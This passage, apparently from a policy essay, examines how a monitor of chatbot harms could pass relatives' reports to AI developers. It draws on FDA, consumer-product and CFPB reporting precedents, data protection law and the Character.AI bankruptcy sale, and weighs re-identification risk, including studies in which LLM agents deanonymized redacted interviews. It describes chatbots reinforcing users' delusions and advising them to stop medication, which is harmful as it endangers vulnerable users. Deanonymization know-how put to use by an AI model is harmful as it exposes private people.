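2. A court orders disclosure in a malpractice case between the patient and the person who reported.
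3. The patient asks for the report, in which case they receive it without anyone else's name.

The FDA justified the rule by citing what voluntary reports had achieved. They had contributed to the withdrawal of an antibiotic, temafloxacin, and to warnings about latex allergy. A physician had also reported that two patients went blind after eye surgery with a device, and an FDA investigation led to the device's recall. The agency concluded that the benefit to public health outweighed a plaintiff's need to find out who had made a report or who the other patients were.

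The FDA received 31 comments on the draft. One commenter suggested that lawyers could see the names if they promised not to write them down or contact anybody. The FDA refused, because this would still have exposed people who feared being identified. Other commenters wanted courts to stop admitting the reports as evidence unless the reporter had knowingly included false information. The FDA refused that too, and it still releases the substance of reports after removing the names. A plaintiff can therefore show that a company received forty reports of liver failure without learning who the patients were.

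The rule doesn't cover people whom federal law requires to report. The FDA assumed that they would obey the law anyway.

The rule doesn't stop the FDA and a manufacturer from exchanging information. It protects a report once the manufacturer has it, which is the stage at which a harm monitor can offer the least protection. A monitor can make a developer promise confidentiality, but a contract doesn't override a court order. The 1995 rule wouldn't help either, unless regulators treated the chatbot as a medical device.

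The third exception would also work differently in a family. The FDA thought it harmless to give patients the reports about them because most would already know which doctor had written them. If the paramedic requested the report about himself, the monitor could delete his sister's name, but he would still know who had copied 400 pages from his account. The FDA also declined to warn reporters before releasing a report to the patient, partly because the reporters could no longer withdraw it. A monitor could do better by telling the sister from the start that her brother may read what she wrote.

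### How far a chatbot resembles a medicine

Drug companies investigate reports because the law has long required it. They must keep records of adverse events in patients and report them to the FDA, within 15 days if an event is both serious and unexpected. A company that fails to set up a system for this can lose its approval to sell the drug. When the FDA mailed a report to a manufacturer, the company already had a department to handle it. Laws on AI incidents are only beginning to create similar duties, so a monitor might write to a developer that has no such department.

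The closure of the MedWatch program is poor evidence that AI developers could manage without reports from outsiders. Manufacturers supply most of the FDA's reports about drugs, so the program filled a small gap in what they knew. But relatives who write to the Human Line Project may never have contacted a developer.

A drug is also much easier to describe than a chatbot. Every tablet from a batch should contain the same thing. The 1986 Act requires whoever gives a vaccine to record the lot number at the time, before anyone knows whether something will go wrong, so vaccine reports include it. The sister has no record of which version of the chatbot wrote each page. Developers could easily fix this by printing the version and date beside each reply when someone exports a conversation. A monitor could then tell whether several reports concern the same release.

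The sister's report would differ from a doctor's even if it included the exact version number. A drug report describes what happened to a patient's body, usually in a few lines. The manufacturer can investigate liver failure without reading what the patient believes about God or has written about their family. To reproduce a delusional conversation, an engineer may need a transcript that includes those private details.

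The MedWatch form was also designed for health professionals, who have their own duties of confidentiality and would normally leave out anything the manufacturer didn't need. It let the person filling it in decide whether the manufacturer could know their name, but it had no box for the patient, whose illness the report described. Copying that form would let the paramedic's sister withhold her own name but give her brother no say.

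## Consent to passing a report on

The paramedic's sister clearly wants the monitor to do something with her letter, but the monitor can't infer that she wants the chatbot's developer to read it, let alone that her brother would agree. It needs to know who consents, who may receive the report, in what form, for what purpose, and whether anyone can change their mind later. People may accept some recipients, forms or purposes and refuse others, so a single box marked "I agree to share this report" leaves most of these questions unanswered.

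### Who has to consent

The sister can decide what happens to her own name and words, but she can't decide for her brother. He is an adult, and a sibling normally can't consent for another adult unless a court has appointed them guardian or the adult has granted them power of attorney. Her letter is mostly about him, so her permission probably covers less of it than she assumes.

The 400 pages may also describe his patients. He owes them confidentiality, so he can't authorise anyone to pass those passages on. The monitor won't track down a woman he drove to hospital in March to ask for her consent, so it has to remove what he wrote about her, whatever the brother and sister agree.

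Reporters may also have motives of their own. Former partners sent some of the reports that the researchers at King's College London studied. Nothing suggests that those reports were malicious, but a parent in a custody dispute could use a harm report to put the other parent's mental illness on record. A monitor that hears only one side would struggle to notice. Asking the affected person is courteous and also helps the monitor check the report.

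### What they consent to

Permission to share a report with one recipient doesn't cover sharing it with another. King's received its reports for non-commercial academic study only, so it could not give them to OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, however useful they might have been. Some people would trust a regulator but not the company, while others fear the authorities more.

The form of release matters just as much. The paramedic might agree to share a summary of his case but not the conversation itself. A pointer is the easiest form to misunderstand, because it contains no text. An honest request for consent would explain that staff could use the pointer to read his whole account, and that if it were sent with the sister's letter, they would learn that this particular customer went to hospital.

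The paramedic's consent may also depend on how the company would use his report. Engineers could use it to look for a fault, build a test or train a model. The company's lawyers could use it to prepare for a lawsuit, and other staff could use it as grounds to close his account. He might welcome its use in a test but object to all the other uses.

### Changing one's mind

Withdrawing consent gets harder at each stage. Before the monitor sends the report, it can delete its copy. Afterwards, it also has to ask the developer to delete the report, and trust the developer to do so. If engineers have turned the conversation into a test, they can remove the test.

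Once a company has trained a model on the text, it cannot simply delete the text from the model. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies, and mixes each document's influence with that of all the others. The company could train a new model without the text, but this would be very expensive. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that make a model less likely to reproduce particular material, but it is difficult to show that nothing remains.

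Regulators have occasionally made companies delete trained models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, did this to the photo app company Everalbum, which had built face recognition models from users' photos. The European Data Protection Board, a body of the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that whether a trained model still contains personal data depends on the case. Neither is much help to one man who regrets sharing 400 pages. A monitor should treat training as irreversible and either forbid it in its agreement with the developer or ask the person reporting for separate consent.

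### Data protection law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people, and Britain has kept very similar rules. It gives extra protection to information about health and religious belief, both of which the paramedic's conversation may contain. An organisation that handles such information needs an ordinary legal basis and must also meet one of a list of special conditions. Several could be relevant to a harm monitor:

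- The person concerned has given explicit consent.
- Someone's life is at stake, and the person concerned is physically or legally unable to consent.
- The work serves public health or scientific research, and EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards.
- The organisation needs the information for a legal claim.
- The person has obviously made the information public, for instance by posting the conversation.

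The research condition helps a university more than a small campaign group, and it fits a study better than sending reports to a company's engineers. Many organisations handle ordinary personal data on the ground of "legitimate interests", which requires no consent, but that ground alone isn't enough for information about someone's health.

The GDPR also makes it hard to forward a report without the knowledge of the person it describes. An organisation that obtains personal data from a third party must normally inform that person within a month, or when it first passes the data on if that is sooner, and must disclose the source. If the monitor sent the paramedic's transcript to a developer, it would have to write to him and say that his sister had supplied it. The GDPR makes an exception where telling the person would seriously impair the purpose of the work, but the monitor would probably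 struggle to rely on it for a man who will be home in a few weeks.

None of this applies to truly anonymous information, so a count or a short summary is much easier to send. But removing a name doesn't necessarily make a report anonymous.

### Data protection law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The health privacy rules known as HIPAA apply to hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors. The hospital that treated the paramedic could not normally send his notes to a harm monitor without his authorisation. His sister could describe the same illness to anyone, because the rules don't apply to her. They wouldn't usually apply to the monitor or the developer either.

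Some states have filled part of this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 generally requires an organisation to get consent before sharing information about a person's health, unless it must share the information to provide something the person asked for. The law has no general exemption for nonprofits. The FTC can also act against companies that break their privacy promises. In much of the country, though, a monitor's main obligations would be those in its own privacy policy.

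University researchers follow another set of rules, under which an ethics board can waive consent for low-risk research that would be impracticable without the waiver. The waiver covers the research, so a team that wanted to give the same material to a developer would need to raise that with the board.

An American monitor might therefore be free to forward a transcript that a European one could not. It would still have to justify forwarding it to the paramedic, if he found out, and to anyone considering sending it a report.

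### Children, people in crisis and the dead

Parents normally consent for young children. For online services, the GDPR lets each country set the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent for themselves, while American law requires a parent's permission for children under 13. These ages govern sign-ups rather than harm reports, so they don't settle whether a 15-year-old should have a say when his mother sends his conversations to a monitor.

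The monitor should ask older children for consent as well as their parents. A teenager who told a chatbot that a parent hits him would have an excellent reason to object to that parent deciding for him, and asking the parent for permission could put him in danger. If a conversation suggests abuse at home, the monitor should contact a child protection service before it contacts the family.

Adults in crisis may temporarily lack capacity, the ability to understand and weigh a particular decision. The paramedic might be unable to decide about his transcript this week but able to next month. Permission given during a crisis can be as unreliable as a refusal. Someone who believes he has discovered a great truth may be eager for the world to read about it, like the people who wrote delightedly to Sam Altman. A monitor that gets permission during an episode should ask again after the person recovers.

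The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, though member states can make their own rules, and Denmark protects it for ten years. HIPAA protects medical records for 50 years after death and lets the estate's representative make decisions about them. A monitor would usually ask the executor or the closest relatives for consent, and they may disagree with each other. The dead person may also have hidden things from them, as Sophie Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents. Her mother wrote about them, and nobody can know whether Sophie would have agreed. The family's wish to prevent another death is a strong reason to share such a conversation, but the monitor still has to protect the living people mentioned in it.

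### Product safety reports travel without a name

American product safety law lets a manufacturer see a complaint without learning who filed it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission runs a public database of reports about harm from products such as cots and heaters. Under the U.S. Code, consumers, health professionals, child care providers and public bodies can submit reports. They must describe the product and the harm, identify the manufacturer, give their contact details, confirm that the report is accurate as far as they know, and agree to its inclusion in the database.

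The Commission must then send the report to the manufacturer within five business days "to the extent practicable". It can include the reporter's name and contact details only with their express written consent, and the manufacturer may use those details only to verify the report. If the model or serial number is missing, the Commission must ask the reporter for it or for a photograph, but it can't delay the report while it waits.

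The manufacturer can send comments and ask the Commission to publish them with the report. It can also ask the Commission to remove trade secrets, and can go to court if the Commission refuses. The report normally goes online within ten business days of reaching the manufacturer. If someone notifies the Commission before then that the report contains a material error, the Commission can delay publication by up to five days. If the Commission agrees that there is an error, it must remove the error, correct it or add an explanation. When it finds an error after publication, it has seven business days to do the same.

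A monitor could adopt most of this without a law requiring it. It could send the sister's account to the developer within a week, leave out her name, and ask her separately whether an engineer may call to check the dates. Letting the developer comment would also be useful, because it might know that the product had changed since her brother used it.

Disputes over accuracy would be harder to resolve. The Commission can investigate a heater on its own, but if a developer denies that its chatbot wrote a certain reply, the best evidence is in the developer's records. A monitor could publish both accounts and invite the developer to show the user the log of his conversation.

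Like the MedWatch form, the law gives a say only to the person submitting the report, who may be a relative or a doctor. That causes few problems when the report describes a burn from a heater, but a report about the paramedic's delusions would reveal much more about him, even without his name.

### Consumer finance complaints travel with a name

When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes a complaint to a bank, it has to identify the customer so that the bank can find and correct the account. According to the CFPB's *How we share complaint data*, personal details "help the company identify the consumer". The bureau asks for separate permission only when it wants to publish the customer's words.

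According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bureau received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to companies, nearly always within a day. Companies have 15 days to reply, or up to 60 if they need longer and explain why. They answered 99.6% of the complaints they were sent on time. They closed 53% with an explanation and 37% with a non-monetary remedy, such as correcting a record. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of all complaints, so these results mostly reflect how a few very large companies handle one kind of problem.

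The sister would have trouble using this system. A representative can complain for a customer, but companies can return a complaint from someone the customer hasn't authorised. Companies returned about 63,200 complaints for that reason in 2025, and one credit reporting company accounted for more than 60% of them. The bureau blames much of the misuse of its system on credit repair firms, so the figure is weak evidence of how often companies return complaints from worried relatives.

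From 2015 the bureau also published complainants' own descriptions, known as narratives, if they ticked a box to consent. An association of news organisations had argued that people should at most have the right to opt out of publication, since the public could request the records anyway. The bureau explained in *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* that it preferred to let customers choose. It excluded complaints from third parties, so it would not have published the sister's account.

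The CFPB promised on its consent form that refusing would not affect how it handled the complaint. It also warned that removing personal details would reduce but not eliminate the risk of identification. Software first removed those details, then a staff member read the text, and a second program checked the result, according to the CFPB's *Publication of Consumer Response Complaint Narratives* (2023). The bureau also removed age, gender and references to other people. Anyone could withdraw consent later, but the bureau could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

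On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives. It argued that they were unverified and one-sided, misled consumers and needlessly damaged companies' reputations. It still forwards complaints and publishes basic facts about them, such as the product, the company and whether it replied on time. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that a proposed staffing plan would leave the complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025.

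The loss matters because the narratives helped outsiders find problems. In *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*, Jacobs (2026) describes using them repeatedly as a reporter at ProPublica. The bureau is moving the old narratives to an archive of records released under freedom of information law. It didn't explain in its announcement whether people can still withdraw their narratives from the archive, although it promised on the original form that they could change their minds at any time.

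### How many people opt in

In June 2015, when the first 7,700 narratives appeared, the CFPB reported that more than half of the people who complained online had agreed to publication. By August 2026, about 3.84 million of the 17.2 million complaints in the database, or 22%, had a published narrative, according to Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB Pulls 3M Complaint Narratives*. The share of people who agreed when asked is at least 22%, because the total includes complaints from before 2015 and from people who never saw the consent box.

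These people were describing their own money troubles to a government agency, with their names removed. Nobody has comparable figures for people deciding whether to let a chatbot company read about their psychosis, and it would be unwise to assume that half would agree. A monitor could find out fairly cheaply by asking for consent to each recipient and form of release separately and publishing the results.

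### After the developer has the report

A developer may change owners after someone consents to it reading their report. Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends, therapists and romantic partners, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including users' conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale also included location data and the company's internal risk scores for users it had flagged.

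Many of those users had reason to think their conversations were private. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted a Character.AI chatbot telling a user it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office called the company's actual privacy policy ambiguous. The company argued that the policy allowed the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

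The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed the day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million under an agreement that did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on a name, and the backer turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. The court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review it, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

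On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling to a data buyer. The new owner will run the platform and receive adults' conversations so that those users can keep using their accounts. Accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale at the end of the month.

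Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale protects only the children whose age the company knows. The data of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 could still be sold. The buyer also gets the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should first establish what data the company used to build them.

If a developer goes bankrupt, a forwarded harm report could have even less protection than a user's chats. American bankruptcy law restricts some sales of personal information that customers gave a company to obtain its product, but those restrictions might not cover a report that came from a monitor. Even if the developer had promised the monitor never to sell the report, it could sometimes abandon that contract in bankruptcy and leave the monitor with only a claim for money. It would be safer to require the developer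 to delete each report when the investigation ends. The monitor should also decide what would happen to its own files if it ran out of money.

### When someone is in danger

Suppose the 400 pages showed that the paramedic planned to kill a particular colleague. The monitor should call the police or his doctors first, without waiting for his consent. They could find him and warn the colleague, whereas the developer could do little more than close his account.

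The law generally leaves room for passing on a report without consent to prevent serious harm. HIPAA allows hospitals and doctors to disclose information to someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. A harm monitor is not a therapist and may have no such duty, but the reasoning suggests that confidentiality has limits. The GDPR also allows personal data to be shared to save another person's life, but only if the person the data describes is unable to consent. If that person is able to consent and refuses, the monitor needs another legal ground.

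Serious threats are hard to identify, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed. Calling the police too readily can also do harm, because a visit could terrify a man who already believes that people are watching him. Before sending a report, two members of staff should agree that the threat is specific and imminent. They should send only what the recipient needs and record why they sent it. The form should mention this exception where people will see it before they fill it in.

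The danger can also come from the product. If several people report in one week that a chatbot is telling users to stop taking their medication, the monitor should tell the developer the same day. It can do this without identifying anyone. It could send the chatbot's replies with everything the users wrote removed, or describe the pattern and give the date it seemed to begin.

### Opt-in, opt-out or neither

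Requiring everyone to opt in protects people best, but it would skew the reports developers see. People who have recovered and feel fairly comfortable about what happened are the most likely to agree. Those who still believe their delusions may refuse, and those who have died can't consent, so developers would receive few transcripts from the worst cases.

An opt-out system would supply more reports. It is reasonable for the sister, who can read the form and untick a box, but makes no sense for her brother, who can't object to a report he doesn't know about. Under the GDPR, silence doesn't count as consent in any case.

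The monitor can ask for more consent as the report reveals more, rather than apply one rule to everything. In the paramedic's case, this could work as follows, if the law where he lives allows it.

| Form of release | What the monitor needs before sending it to the developer |
|---|---|
| Count | Nothing beyond a notice on the form |
| Structured summary | No objection from the sister, and no detail that points to her brother |
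| Redacted transcript | Her brother's consent, once he is well enough to decide |
| Full transcript | His consent, and the removal of anything about his patients |
| Pointer | His consent, after the monitor explains that staff could read the whole account |

Training a model on any of the text would need his separate consent, and an emergency could override the table.

While the monitor waits, it could ask the sister to keep the 400-page transcript and send only her letter, so that it doesn't store material it has no permission to use. She knows her brother well enough to judge when to raise the subject. If she is afraid to tell him what she did, the monitor can still send the summary, but the transcript should stay with her.

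## The risk that a report identifies someone

Under those rules, the monitor can send a summary of the paramedic's case without asking him only if nothing in it identifies him. Direct identifiers, such as a name, phone number or account name, each identify one person on their own. His age, job and town are indirect identifiers, because many people share each one but very few share all three. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known calculation that ZIP code, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

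Re-identification means working out who a record describes when it no longer contains direct identifiers. A stranger, someone who knows the paramedic, or the chatbot's developer might do it. A change to the record that stops a stranger may not hinder the developer at all.

### Counting the people who fit

Privacy researchers often measure this risk with k-anonymity. A set of records is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others on a chosen list of details. If k is 5 and the list is age band, job and region, anyone who knows those three facts about a person can't narrow the search to fewer than five records.

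Strictly, k counts the matching records in the release. The monitor probably has only one report about a paramedic, so that report's k is 1 however large his town is. For a single report, counting the people in the population who fit the description is more useful, because an outsider doesn't know whose sister wrote to the monitor.

Suppose the town of 30,000 has 40 paramedics (all numbers here are invented). Twelve are men in their thirties, and one of those twelve was hospitalized with delusions that month. A summary that included all these details would fit only one person. The monitor could make the summary less specific in several ways.

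| Change to the summary | People who fit | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Nothing |
| "This year" instead of the month | 1 | The best clue to the model version |
| "Adult" instead of "in his thirties" | 1 | Very little |
| No occupation | 2 | A possible trigger for the delusions |
| A region of 3 million people instead of the town | 3 | Very little |
| The region, and "health worker" instead of "paramedic" | 15 | Very little |
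| The region, and no occupation | 200 | A possible trigger for the delusions |

The hospital admission is the rarest detail, so changing another detail protects the paramedic only if the new description also fits other people admitted with delusions. Removing the month doesn't help, because none of the town's other paramedics were admitted with delusions all year. It also deprives the developer of valuable information, since a faulty version may be in use for only a few days, as the GPT-4o update was. Replacing the town with a region and the job with "health worker" hides him among 15 people. An engineer would hardly miss either detail, though the company may need to know his country.

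This calculation covers only the details on the list. If the summary adds that he thought the sirens were sending him messages, anyone who heard him say so can rule out the other 14 people. A transcript contains thousands of such unlisted details, so nobody can calculate its k.

A group of identical records can also reveal sensitive information about a person if that information is true of everyone in the group. If the monitor publishes five identical records of male health workers who all had delusions, a colleague who knows that the paramedic is one of them learns that he had delusions, even without knowing which record is his.

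### A Canadian court on a single field

Even naming the province a report came from can risk identifying someone. In 2001 Mike Gordon, a producer at the Canadian broadcaster CBC, asked the health ministry for its database of suspected drug reactions. The ministry eventually released most of the fields but withheld the province each report came from, and Gordon went to court. Gibson (2008) ruled for the ministry in *Gordon v. Minister of Health*.

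The database held more than 180,000 reports. A consultant from the national statistics agency looked for reports with a unique combination of year, outcome, sex and age. Adding the province increased the number of unique reports by more than 16,000. The risk was greater in small places. Prince Edward Island, with about 138,000 people, sent 13 reports in 2005, and Yukon sent five.

A ministry official then compared the database with online obituaries and said that knowing the province made it relatively easy to identify people. Even without province data, CBC journalists had already used the database and obituaries in 2003 to find the family of a 26-year-old student who had died, though they weren't certain they had the right person.

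Gibson decided that there was "a serious possibility that an individual could be identified" from the information, alone or combined with other available information. The law allowed the ministry to name the province anyway if the public interest clearly outweighed the loss of privacy, but the CBC had offered no evidence of how naming it would improve public health.

The evidence was weaker than the ruling makes it seem. The CBC's lawyer objected that the ministry hadn't put forward any of its witnesses as experts, and that the witnesses hadn't allowed for the many drug reactions nobody reports. The second objection matters because a record can be unique in the database even when several people in the province fit it, if the others never sent a report. But the CBC brought no calculation of its own, and in Yukon, with about 31,000 people, the number who fit a record would often be very small.

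The paramedic's town has about as many people as Yukon. A monitor that applied Gibson's test would have to leave the town out of the report, but could include it under the American vaccine law, which protects little more than names, addresses and telephone numbers.

### A stranger with a search engine

A stranger trying to identify someone has only the report and public information. Until recently, identifying the person in an anonymous account usually took skill and hours of work, but language models have made it much easier and faster.

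In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted using its software, about how professionals used AI. The company had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. Models with web search linked six of those 24 to particular publications. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author, so a correct match identifies the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

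Li told Anthropic the next day and suggested taking the interviews down. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It left the interviews online and clarified the description. A monitor that describes its transcripts as redacted should also say whether it expects the redaction to prevent identification.

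Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They gave the model a summary of each user's posts, with names and links removed. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that these people were much easier to identify than most users because they had not been trying to hide.

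The largest test avoids some of the uncertainty about who the right person is. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) started with 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. They had a model write a realistic interview with each person from facts on their public web pages. They then removed the direct identifiers and asked other models to name the person, with the Reddit posts hidden from the search results. The best five of the 15 set-ups each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people.

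With web search turned off, three models still named between 15% and 28% of the people, apparently from what they had learned in training. High-confidence answers from the six strongest set-ups were right at least 89% of the time, so a stranger could discard the doubtful answers and keep a fairly reliable list.

These results probably overstate the risk to the paramedic. Scientists publish papers, and everyone in the Reddit sample had a public web page, while there may be almost nothing about him online. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, they found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4%. But the answers in one of their invented interviews come to about 800 words, and his 400 pages would give a model far more text to use.

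A wrong answer can also hurt someone. When a model had the right name in its search results but chose a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. If that happened with the redacted transcript, the model might name one of the other eleven men at the ambulance station.

Identifying someone takes a stranger even less work if the conversation is already online. In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to a conversation could tick a box to let search engines find it. Fortune (2025) reported that Google indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, including some highly personal ones, even though users saw a warning. OpenAI soon removed the option. Its security chief said the option gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*). The AI Incident Database's *Users of ChatGPT* page lists a broader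 allegation that search engines and archives exposed more than 100,000 conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other chatbots.

If the paramedic had ever made one of his conversations public in this way, somebody could search the web for a sentence from the redacted transcript and find the original, including the names. If the sister sends the monitor a share link instead of copied pages, the monitor shouldn't forward it, because anyone with the link may be able to open the conversation.

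### Someone who knows him

A colleague at the ambulance station could identify the paramedic without a search engine, because he knows that the paramedic went off sick that month and may remember him talking about a chatbot. The ministry official in Gordon's case made the same point about neighbours and hospital workers, who could combine a record with what they already knew.

How much this matters depends on what the colleague learns. A summary might show only that a chatbot was involved in an illness he had already heard about. A transcript could show what the paramedic believes about God, what he has said about his marriage and what he thinks of the colleague. The paramedic could also lose his job if his managers recognised him in the transcript and decided he was unfit to treat patients.

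It is very hard to redact a text so that people who know its subject can't identify them. A member of the monitor's staff would delete the paramedic's name and employer but might leave in a mention of his three-legged greyhound, which everyone at the station has met. The sister would notice that detail, so the monitor should show her the summary before sending it. But she won't know everything his colleagues know, and only he can judge which details in the 400 pages they would recognise.

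### The developer

The developer may still have the original conversation. Suppose the paramedic wrote that the sirens were spelling out a message in the order of the streets. Redaction software would leave that sentence unchanged because it contains no name, but an engineer who searched the company's stored chats for those words would probably find a single account.

Deleting everything the paramedic wrote would not prevent this, because the developer also has the chatbot's replies. In an urgent case a monitor might send only those replies, and the developer could still trace them to him. A redacted transcript can therefore lead the developer to the conversation much as a pointer would, so the paramedic needs the same warning before he agrees to share it.

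No company is publicly known to have traced a harm report like this. A company would need a way to search a vast number of chats, and its privacy rules might forbid the search. But outside information has led OpenAI to an account before. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told the Canadian government that the company found the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account after the killer's name became public (O'Leary, 2026).

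The developer might be able to identify the person from a summary alone. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues turned people's writing into short descriptions and searched for the closest match among many candidates. When they tuned the method so that 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of a set of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. A developer could run a similar search on its own users, and it would also know when each was active. Someone who wrote for hours a day over six weeks and then stopped on the day of the hospital admission could be easy to spot.

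But the engineer needs the dates to work out the model version. Developers could ease this conflict by publishing when they change each product. The monitor could then look up the version and report that instead of the dates.

A text search fails if the company no longer has the text. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps saved chats, including archived ones, until the user deletes them. It schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days and may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days. It can keep a deleted chat for longer if security or the law requires it, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's account. In that last case, a search might find the text without revealing who wrote it.

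OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that administrators decide how long to keep chats in the versions of ChatGPT for companies and universities. If the ambulance service had provided the paramedic's account, it would set the limit. When other companies build products on OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI deletes its logs of that traffic after 30 days and keeps none for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. The company that runs the product may still have its own copy.

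Lawsuits can also extend these limits. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was still holding some users' data from April to September of that year because of its dispute with *The New York Times*. Only a small legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations, so an engineer with a harm report shouldn't be able to search it.

The paramedic could therefore usually prevent a text search from identifying him by deleting his history and waiting about a month, but the developer would then lose its best evidence.

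### What could happen to the user

Being found isn't necessarily bad for the paramedic. The company would already have the conversation, and its engineers could see which model and settings produced it. From the report, the company would also learn that he went into hospital and that a relative has complained. Staff would then have a reason to read an account that the software may never have flagged.

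That reader may notice other things and refer the account to the staff who can ban users or call the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), those staff also consider the user's behaviour over time and can close any other accounts the user has, though users can appeal. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI may also pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several conversations because the user seemed fixated on violence.

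Having a delusion doesn't break OpenAI's rules, so the paramedic would probably keep his account. But a man who believes his colleagues are plotting against him may write things that look like threats. If the company closed his account, he might guess that someone had reported him, and if he has only one sister, he could work out that it was her.

Police referrals can lead to arrests. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after Anthropic reported a conversation in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) attributes the account to an arrest report and notes that Anthropic had not confirmed it. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's own systems flagged the conversation, so the case doesn't show that a third-party report of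 harm would have the same result.

Authorities can also ask a company for a user's data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. These are very few compared with the number of ChatGPT users, but police could first learn from a report that a conversation exists.

### Redaction and paraphrase

Wen and Li tested several ways of protecting a transcript on 143 of their invented interviews. At least one set-up had already solved each interview, so the starting figures are high by design. They then reran twelve set-ups after each kind of change.

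| Change to the transcript | Average share of people named | Share named by the best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Software masks names, places and similar terms | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| The same masking, then a paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks picks the passages to remove | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The masking software, Microsoft's Presidio, changed only 0.42% of the characters. It looks for set categories of words, but the identifying clue is often an ordinary phrase that combines a job, a project and a number of years. The model trained on earlier attacks did much better by removing 2.64% of the text. Its training data showed which details the attackers searched for, but the model hasn't been tested on other kinds of people or on attackers outside that data.

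False details worked about as well, but at least one set-up still named 99 of the 143 people. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. In a harm report, false details would also lead the developer to investigate events that didn't happen as described. The monitor would at least have to say what kinds of details it had changed.

Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone, which cut the average to 21.6%. A stranger would leave that instruction out. Some of the strongest models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and a company's safeguards can't be relied on either.

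Staff can check the software's work, as they did at the CFPB, but this too only reduces the risk.

This redaction doesn't stop the developer from finding the conversation, because it can search for a single sentence that the monitor left intact. Paraphrasing the whole conversation prevents the developer from finding it by exact words, but not by meaning. Paraphrasing could also spoil the evidence, because a chatbot that agreed with the paramedic's own words might not agree with a tidier version. A reconstructed conversation with an invented user protects the paramedic better, provided the monitor also changes the story.

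### Counts with a minimum size or added noise

Counts are much easier to protect. Many statistical agencies refuse to publish a figure for a very small group, and a monitor could adopt a minimum of, say, ten reports, so that it never published "one health worker in this region". It would also have to make sure nobody could recover a hidden figure by subtraction. If it published a total of 41 reports, with 23 from one region and 15 from another, anyone could work out that the third region had three.

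Subtraction also works over time. If the monitor reported 40 cases on Monday and 41 on Tuesday, a developer that knew about the paramedic's admission might guess that he was the new case. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn this way by adding random noise to each figure. Call the method M, and let D and D′ be two sets of reports that differ by one person's report. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

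Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

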